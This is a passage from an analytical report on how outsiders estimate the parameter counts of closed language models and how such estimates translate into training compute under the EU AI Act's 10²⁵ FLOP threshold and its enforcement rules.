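| Grok 4.20 | 768 billion | Benjamin and Lawrence, obscure facts | 2026 | 0.5 trillion | B | 1.5 |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | 296 billion | Li's line | 2026 | 1 trillion | B | 3.4 |
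| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 152 billion | Li's line | 2026 | 671 billion | A | 4.4 |

Li's paper lists scores for the last two models but no size estimates, so the estimates here come from putting those scores into his calibration line. Both models have known sizes. DeepSeek published the weights of V3.1, and Nikolić includes Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro among his open models at a trillion parameters. MiMo-V2-Pro is graded B instead of A because Li and Nikolić disagree about whether it is open.

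These accidental tests went much worse than the Grok estimates. Li's interval extends a factor of 3.2 either way, so its upper limit is 487 billion parameters for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 948 billion for MiMo-V2-Pro. Both true sizes are larger. Li's intervals therefore contain the true size for three of the five models. If they had 90 percent coverage and the models were independent, two or more misses would happen about 8 percent of the time. This suggests that the true coverage may be lower, but the sample is tiny, and Grok-3 and Grok-4 are hardly independent.

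DeepSeek-V3.1 also suggests that further training can cause errors in the estimates. DeepSeek-V3, V3.1 and V3.2 all have 671 billion parameters, and Li's comparison of their wrong answers suggests that DeepSeek kept training the same base. Yet when the models answer without reasoning, his line gives 642 billion for V3, 152 billion for V3.1 and 422 billion for V3.2. His estimates for successive versions of Claude Opus fall in a very similar way, which supports his view that those models didn't shrink.

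Li's full results allow a larger check, but not a blind one, because many of the models were used to fit the line. The results include 44 runs of open models with known sizes of at least 100 billion parameters, counting runs with and without reasoning separately. In 35 of these runs (80 percent), the estimate is within a factor of 3.2 of the true size. Among the misses, the method estimates 1.5 trillion parameters for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion, and 16 billion for MiniMax-M1, which has 456 billion.

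Li describes two errors as among the worst in his test, but the same results contradict them. His text gives estimates of 490 billion parameters for Nemotron-70B and 18 billion for Llama 4 Scout, while the full results give 86 billion and 35 billion. The figures in the full results agree with the published line, so the numbers in the text are probably left over from the earlier version.

The table omits estimates based on speed or price because Epoch AI and the price regression by Premoli and colleagues covered closed models whose developers have never confirmed a size. It also omits Nikolić's lower bounds because a lower bound can be correct and still be far below the true size.

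### Reported sizes that are too weak to score

The best-known example is SemiAnalysis's unconfirmed report that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters. GPT-4 scored 68.6 percent on Li's questions, which corresponds to about 620 billion parameters, with an interval from 194 billion to just under 2 trillion. The reported size is nearly three times the estimate but within the interval, so the test neither confirms nor refutes the report.

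The evidence for gpt-3.5-turbo is more contradictory. In 2023, Microsoft researchers listed it at 20 billion parameters in a paper on CodeFusion, a system for generating code. They then withdrew the paper, explaining that they had taken the number from a *Forbes* article and had no direct knowledge of it. The figure had attracted attention because Microsoft is OpenAI's partner, but that partnership is no reason to trust a number taken from *Forbes*.

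Gpt-3.5-turbo's recall score also suggests that it has more than 20 billion parameters in total. It scored 62.2 percent on Li's questions, while no open model in his results with fewer than 100 billion parameters scored above 57.2 percent. His fitted line implies a total of about 245 billion. That is compatible with Finlayson and colleagues' guess of about 7 billion active parameters if the model is a mixture of experts. However, the two estimates may refer to different versions of the model, and frequent guessing may have raised its recall score.

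A later Microsoft paper on MEDEC, a test of finding errors in medical notes, listed sizes for several OpenAI models. Kellogg (2025) reproduces the list in *Bluesky Thread*: about 175 billion parameters for ChatGPT, 1.76 trillion for GPT-4, 200 billion for GPT-4o, 8 billion for GPT-4o-mini, 100 billion for o1-mini and 300 billion for o1-preview. Kellogg notes that the researchers described these figures as officially unconfirmed estimates from public articles, so they are not a leak, although people have treated them as one.

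If "ChatGPT" means gpt-3.5-turbo, MEDEC's figure of 175 billion is almost nine times CodeFusion's 20 billion, so the two groups at Microsoft can't both have been using reliable inside information. The 175 billion is also the published size of GPT-3, and the width measured by Finlayson and colleagues rules out a dense model that large. MEDEC's figure of 8 billion for GPT-4o-mini is doubtful too, because the model scored 55.4 percent on Li's questions and no open model with fewer than 10 billion parameters scored above 46 percent. Li's line gives about 92 billion, although 8 billion could still be close to the active parameter count.

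In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance was training a model with as many as 10 trillion parameters. For comparison, it cited "industry estimates" of about 8 trillion for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 5 trillion for Fable 5. Reuters (2026) repeated these figures but could not immediately verify the report. If Fable and Mythos already shared one set of parameters in version 5, at least one of the two figures is wrong. Li's interval for Fable 5 contains both figures and is too wide to help choose between them.

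Musk also made claims about the size of Anthropic's Claude models in April 2026. Like any competitor, he has an incentive to make his own models look efficient or a rival's look expensive. His knowledge of Grok doesn't extend to Claude, so his claims about Claude get an E, though his claims about Grok get a B.

### How one figure turns into several

Erdil, MEDEC and Thompson all give 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o, but their estimates may not be independent. Erdil scaled his figure down from GPT-4's reported size, so it is only as reliable as that report. MEDEC took its figures from public articles. Erdil's article is a likely source, since it came out on December 13, 2024, about two weeks before the MEDEC paper, though Kellogg's summary doesn't identify one. Thompson doesn't explain how he arrived at his figure.

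Thompson cites Erdil as an external check on his estimate for o1, but the sentence he quotes from Erdil's article is about GPT-4o. Thompson writes that Erdil also arrived at about 200 billion parameters for o1. Erdil's article doesn't estimate o1's size, so it doesn't independently support Thompson's figure.

The 1.8 trillion figure spreads in a similar way. Erdil gives it as GPT-4's size without a source or a caveat. Li's full results list it in the same column as the published sizes of open models, without marking it as unconfirmed. Li didn't use it to fit his line, so it doesn't affect his estimates, but someone who copied the table could easily mistake it for a published size.

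Agreement between estimates can also be temporary. Thompson gives an estimate a higher confidence grade when more independent signals agree on it. He compared his estimates with those in the first version of Li's paper and marked Claude Opus 4.6 as a match, at about 5 trillion parameters against 5.3 trillion. Li's revision then lowered that paper's figure to 1.6 trillion, less than a third of Thompson's, so the earlier match should no longer add confidence to his estimate.

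Where Li's number differs from his, Thompson suggests that the model may store more facts per parameter than open models do. That is possible, and results for open models show that storage varies. But if agreement counts as support and disagreement only means that the methods measure different things, the comparison can't count against either method.

To find out whether two figures are independent, a reader has to trace each one back to the original evidence, such as a measured speed, a test score or a named person's statement. Figures based on different evidence can support each other, but two that both come from the SemiAnalysis report count as one piece of evidence, however many articles repeat them.

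### Several methods on the same model

The recall estimate for GPT-4o starts from a different observation, the model's score of 65.4 percent on Li's questions. That score gives about 390 billion parameters, with an interval from 122 billion to 1.2 trillion. Erdil estimated 100 to 400 billion from speed and price. The two ranges overlap between 122 and 400 billion, and both are consistent with Scher's price ceiling of 2 trillion.

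The agreement between Erdil's and Li's estimates for GPT-4o is weaker than it looks, because their methods disagree about GPT-4. Erdil's estimate makes GPT-4o an eighth of GPT-4's size, while Li's makes it more than half. If GPT-4 had the 620 billion parameters that Li's line implies, Erdil's ratio would put GPT-4o at 78 billion, below Li's interval. The two estimates for GPT-4o therefore agree only if GPT-4 was much larger than Li's method estimates from its recall. The conflict was greater in the first version of Li's paper, which put GPT-4o at 720 billion parameters and GPT-4 at 666 billion.

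More people have estimated Claude Opus 4.6, and they disagree far more:

| Source | Evidence | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premoli and colleagues | price | 46 trillion | 14 to 150 trillion |
| Li, first version | obscure facts | 5.3 trillion | 1.8 to 15.6 trillion |
| Thompson | mixed | about 5 trillion | not given |
| Li, revised | obscure facts | 1.6 trillion | 0.5 to 5.1 trillion |
| Benjamin and Lawrence | obscure facts | 1.4 trillion | 0.25 to 8.0 trillion |
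| Nikolić | famous texts | 0.87 trillion | at least 0.43 trillion |

The highest estimate is 53 times the lowest. Most of that spread comes from the price regression, whose lower limit is well above the upper limit of both corrected recall estimates. The regression and the recall estimates can't both be right, and the regression is more likely to be wrong, given its errors on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Without the regression, the remaining five estimates differ by a factor of six. Three of them use the same questions with different scoring rules, so they are not independent. Nikolić's test is the only separate measurement of recall. His estimate of 0.87 trillion parameters falls within Li's revised interval, but both methods face the same objection, that Anthropic's training may have made the model less likely to state facts it has memorized.

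Judging from these estimates, Claude Opus 4.6 probably has between half a trillion and several trillion parameters. Averaging the rows would be a mistake because it would count Li's questions three times, and one failed extrapolation from price would raise the result to about 10 trillion.

### Which sizes become public

Developers choose which sizes to reveal and when. OpenAI let researchers publish measured widths only for models it had deprecated. xAI released the weights of Grok 2 after newer models had replaced it. Musk gave the size of Grok-3 and Grok-4 in the statement announcing that Grok-5 was twice as large. Many Chinese developers routinely publish their weights, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the sizes of their flagship models.

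As a result, the scoring table contains no Claude or Gemini models, and its only OpenAI models are from the GPT-3 era. Li's fold errors of 1.4 and 1.5 for Grok would be a poor guide to his accuracy on Claude. His scoring treats a refusal as ignorance, which most affects models missing from the table. When Claude models fail a question in his three hardest tiers, they decline to answer about 89 percent of the time on average.

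The overall direction of the bias is hard to predict. Developers might disclose the size of a very large model to impress investors, or of a small one to advertise efficiency. Methods fitted to open models will also look more accurate on newly published open models than on closed ones with different data and training. Analysts add further selection bias when they publicise the estimates that turned out well.

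Pre-registration would help with this last problem. Before a model's size becomes public, an analyst would publish a dated estimate with an interval, specifying the exact model version and whether the estimate refers to total or active parameters. Everyone could then see the misses as well as the hits. The analyst would also have to fix the method in advance, including the scoring rule and whether to use runs with or without reasoning. Fixing these choices matters a great deal for Li's method, because its estimates for GPT-5.5 depended heavily on them.

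Gao and Thompson met part of this standard by publishing before the disclosure. Li's estimates for Grok-3 and Grok-4 did not, because the first version of his paper appeared about five months after Musk gave the models' size. Li kept both models out of the calibration, but he could have known their size when he chose his scoring rule.

Open models provide an easy first test of the estimates. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Reuters, far more than any model Li used to fit his line. The line predicts that a model of that size will answer 79 percent of his questions correctly. A score below 71 or above 87 percent would fall outside his interval and would be the first real evidence about whether the line holds above 2 trillion parameters. Li's paper also records estimates for models he treated as closed, from makers that have published other models. These include 1.4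 trillion for Tencent's Hy3 Preview, 1.0 trillion for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and 313 billion for MiniMax M3.

Ten independent models would be enough to show that a method is badly overconfident. Four or more misses in ten would happen only about 1 percent of the time if the method's 90 percent intervals had their stated coverage, but more than half the time if the true coverage were 60 percent.

Pre-registration doesn't require developers to disclose model sizes, though. In December 2024, Erdil gave a probability of about 80 percent that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4. Nobody can score this forecast without knowing the sizes of GPT-4 and most of its successors. Developers could give the sizes to an auditor in confidence, and the auditor could publish each method's median fold error and coverage over a large group of models without revealing any individual model's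 size.

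## From model size to training compute

The EU's AI Act sets the threshold for its strictest rules in training compute, which depends on more than model size. A regulator who knew a closed model's exact parameter count still couldn't determine from that alone whether those rules apply.

### Six operations per parameter per token

The usual approximation for a language model is

$$
C \approx 6ND
$$

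where *C* is the training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* is the number of tokens the model processes in training. A token that the developer uses twice counts twice.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database of models, explains the factor of 6. The forward pass, which produces a prediction, takes two operations per active parameter, both in training and when the model serves customers. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, or four, bringing the total to six.

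The rule leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same formula for models whose parameter count is well above a twelfth of the context length in tokens. Every large model meets that condition. Kaplan and colleagues, whom the guidelines cite for the formula, apply the condition to the hidden dimension instead, and a large model can fail to meet it. With full attention, a model of width 4,096 needs about 8 percent more arithmetic than the rule gives if its training texts are 4,096 tokens long, and twice the rule's figure if they are 49,000 tokens long.

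The guidelines also define *N* as the total number of parameters, because they offer the formula only for dense models. For a mixture of experts, Epoch AI counts only the active experts. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its 37 billion active parameters give 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Using the total of 671 billion instead would give 6 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold.

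### How the errors combine

Suppose an outsider estimates that a closed model has 200 billion active parameters and saw 15 trillion tokens. The rule gives

$$
6 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 1.8 \times 10^{25}
$$

Suppose also that the parameter estimate could be off by a factor of 2 and the token estimate by a factor of 3. If both errors were as large as possible and pointed the same way, the result would be off by a factor of 6. Independent errors partly cancel, though. Because the formula multiplies *N* and *D*, their errors add on a logarithmic scale, and the combined factor is

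$$
\exp\sqrt{(\ln 2)^2 + (\ln 3)^2} \approx 3.7
$$

The range runs from about 5 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which includes the 10²⁵ threshold. If the two factors mark 90 percent intervals and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the model has about a 77 percent chance of being above the threshold. To be 95 percent sure that the model is above the threshold, the outsider would need a central estimate of at least 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

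A better size estimate would help little. If the outsider knew *N* exactly, the factor would fall only from 3.7 to 3, and the range would still start at 6 × 10²⁴. The token count is the larger source of uncertainty, and none of the methods for estimating size measures it.

An estimate of *D* could also plausibly be off by a factor of 3 or more. The European Commission works through six small language models trained on 3.3 to 36 trillion tokens. One with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, while another with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10²³ because its developer used eleven times as many tokens. Erdil explains that when a company expects to spend heavily on serving a model, training a small one for longer can cost less than serving a large one.

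### Which *N* the evidence gives

A measured width gives the closest estimate of active parameters, since the 12*Ld*² rule roughly tracks them even in mixture-of-experts models, but customers can no longer measure width on current flagships. Generation speed can reflect active or total parameters, depending on the provider's batch size. An input price sets a ceiling on active parameters, so it can at best show that a model is below a threshold, and only if the price is extremely low. If a model may have been trained on as many as 45 trillion tokens, it is sure to be under 10²⁵ FLOP only if it has fewer than 37 billion active parameters. On rented H100s running at half their peak rate, that means a price of about 4 cents per million input tokens.

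Memorised facts are the best remaining evidence on the newest closed models, but Li's estimates from them are of total parameters, not the active count that the formula needs. To use them, an outsider has to guess the ratio between the two, which lies between about 11 and 47 in the published mixture-of-experts models compared earlier and is 1 in a dense model. Take a model with a trillion total parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

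| Total divided by active parameters | Active parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 21 billion | 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 11 | 94 billion | 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 1 (dense) | 1 trillion | 9.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The model's training compute is below the EU threshold with either mixture-of-experts ratio, but nine times the threshold if the model is dense. A recall test can't distinguish these cases, and Li's interval adds uncertainty of a factor of 3.2 in each direction.

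Estimating compute from recall may benefit from errors in *N* and *D* that partly cancel in their product. A model trained on unusually few tokens tends to look smaller than it is, so an outsider who assumes a typical token count would underestimate *N* and overestimate *D*. Nobody seems to have tested how well recall predicts compute directly.

### Compute that leaves no trace in size

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not confirmed how much compute either model used. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as on the post-training that follows. New techniques for reasoning models then made extra post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's example, a developer that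 had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI calls this tenfold saving a rough estimate.

On this account, OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model because its rivals were catching up, and doing the same with a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time or too much compute for experiments. The newer model was better even though it had not used more compute.

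The same shift makes 6*ND* a less complete measure of training compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can scale this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. If post-training started at 1 percent of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months, and an outsider who counted only pre-training tokens would miss half of the total. Epoch AI doubts that such growth could last much more than a year.

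In reinforcement learning, the model also generates answers before it is trained on them. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, at two operations per parameter, but the developer may discard most of the output. The same is true of synthetic data. The European Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. If the generating model is the same size as the one in training, each token kept takes 10 × 2 = 20 operations per parameter to generate and 6 to train on. The total of 26 is more than four times what the rule gives.

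Distillation raises the question of whose compute to count. Erdil thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models. For Sonnet, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has denied this, in a statement that Epoch AI quotes in its list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI treats it as an open question whether a small model's total should include the training of a larger one that supplied its data. For the purposes of the AI Act, the Commission's guidelines answer that question and several like it:

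| Work | Counts towards the EU total |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other updates to the parameters | yes |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public, including discarded samples | yes |
| Training earlier weights that the developer merges or starts from | yes |
| Training the larger model used for distillation | no |
| Training separate reward models | no |
| Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something | no |
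| Safety tests and other evaluations | no |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | no |

The exclusion of failed experiments matters because experiments use so much compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 even if its final run was smaller. An outsider estimating from a company's spending or its stock of chips would therefore overstate the figure the law uses.

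The Commission also treats everything a provider does to its own model after pre-training starts as work on one model. A series of updates under new names can therefore push a model over the threshold after its release.

### Estimating compute when the size is unknown

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when a developer has published enough detail. Otherwise it multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the utilisation, which is typically 30 to 50 percent in large runs. This second method needs no parameter count. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days.

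When both size and hardware are secret, Epoch AI can infer compute from benchmark scores, a method it calls imputation. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose compute is known. It then reads off the compute that matches the closed model's score on each curve and takes the median. Better training methods raise scores without extra compute, so Epoch AI fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. To test the method, it left out models of known compute and estimated their compute from the rest. For the last three rows, it left out the whole Llama 3 family at once.

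| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Fold error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 2.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 |

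The average error is a factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0, which is respectable for a method that uses only test scores. But five of the models were trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the method estimated more than that for two of them.

Some of Epoch AI's figures for closed models are also hard to reconcile. It imputes 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5 and estimates 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok-3 from hardware and public statements. These figures differ by a factor of seven, yet in its note on Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI groups the two models as a comparable "next generation".

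For GPT-4o, Epoch AI imputes 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, and Erdil estimated about 200 billion total parameters. If every parameter were active, the 6*ND* rule would imply 32 trillion training tokens. If only a quarter were active, it would imply 127 trillion, several times more than in any of the Commission's examples. Either GPT-4o uses an unusually large share of its parameters for each token, much of its compute went into something other than ordinary training text, or at least one of the estimates is well off. Erdil allowed for a factor-of-two error, which could account for part of the gap.

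Epoch AI doesn't apply imputation to reasoning models, which include most of today's flagships, because they improve their scores by using more compute when they answer. In mid-2025 it listed 33 models as above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. For several of them, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gave no compute estimate and based the listing on the model's performance and the developer's resources. It named another 22 models that were probably below the threshold but that it couldn't confidently exclude.

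Epoch AI's database grades training compute estimates by their uncertainty, with 90 percent intervals that extend a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. GPT-4's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time, has the widest interval. Taken literally, it runs from 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### What the law asks providers for

The 2026 amendments left the EU threshold unchanged. The consolidated text of July 27, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, still presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can change the threshold, and it can also apply the same duties to a model trained with less compute because of that model's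 capabilities or reach. Summaries of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act give a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Under the same assumptions as before, the example model with 200 billion active parameters would have about a 1.5 percent chance of exceeding that.

EU providers have to do this calculation themselves before pre-training starts. If they expect to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the compute to two significant figures and explaining how they estimated it. Under the guidelines, which are not legally binding, the estimate should be accurate to within 30 percent.

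Even below the threshold, providers must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, on request. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists the contents, which include the model's architecture, training process, computational resources and energy consumption. The Commission's *Article 53* page adds that officials must keep this information confidential. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

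Companies that build the model into their own products are entitled to different information. The minimum list in the European Commission's *Annex XII* includes "the architecture and number of parameters" but not training compute. It doesn't specify whether to count total or active parameters, and Article 53 lets providers protect trade secrets. Even so, under the law, a provider should share with some of its business customers the parameter count that outsiders try to infer from speed, price and recall.

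The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since August 2, 2026. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

### Choosing whom to question

An outside estimate is enough to justify asking a provider for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may request a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. It must state its legal basis and purpose, but the article sets no minimum level of suspicion. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power "the foundation of the enforcement architecture", since providers face fines for incomplete or misleading answers.

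For this purpose, missing a model is worse than raising a false alarm, so the top of the plausible range matters more than its centre. If the AI Office wrote to every provider that had not notified it and whose model had a range reaching above 10²⁵ FLOP, some would reply with records showing a lower figure, which would take some paperwork. The Office also shouldn't treat a low estimate as clearing a provider, because refusals can lower the estimate.

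To prove that a provider broke the law by failing to notify, the Commission would have to show that the compute that legally counts had passed 10²⁵, or that the provider knew it would. Accusations based on estimates with a 77 percent chance of being right would be wrong almost a quarter of the time. Even a much higher estimate would depend on an assumed token count, and it couldn't distinguish compute used for failed experiments, which doesn't count, from compute used to generate synthetic data that was later discarded, which does.

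If a provider's answers are insufficient, the rules on the European Commission's *Article 92* page allow the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, with access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Different kinds of access would settle different parts of the calculation:

| Evidence | What it would establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Full logits | width, unless the provider has padded it, and whether two products share a final layer | depth, experts, tokens |
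| Serving configuration | which chips, batch sizes and number formats lie behind a measured speed | tokens, post-training |
| The model's code and configuration | total and active parameters | tokens, post-training |
| Training records | chip-hours, utilisation and tokens, and so the compute itself | little, if they list each run separately |

Full logits would be more useful for linking products than for measuring compute. If two products had the same output subspace, they would probably come from one base model, and their training compute might need to be counted together. Serving records would remove most of the guesswork from speed-based estimates but wouldn't show how long the developer trained the model.

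Only training records address the legal question directly. They allow training compute to be calculated in two ways, which should agree. One multiplies chip-hours by peak speed and utilisation, and the other applies 6*ND* to the logged tokens. A large gap between the results would suggest missing runs, unreported synthetic data or repeated calculations. For example, repeating every forward pass to save memory raises the number of operations the chips perform from 6 to 8 per parameter per token, a third more than the law counts.

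Even a provider's own figure may not settle whether a model exceeds the threshold, because the permitted error is 30 percent. If the reported total is between 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true value could be on either side. The Commission would then need the underlying logs, or it could decide the case on the model's capabilities instead.
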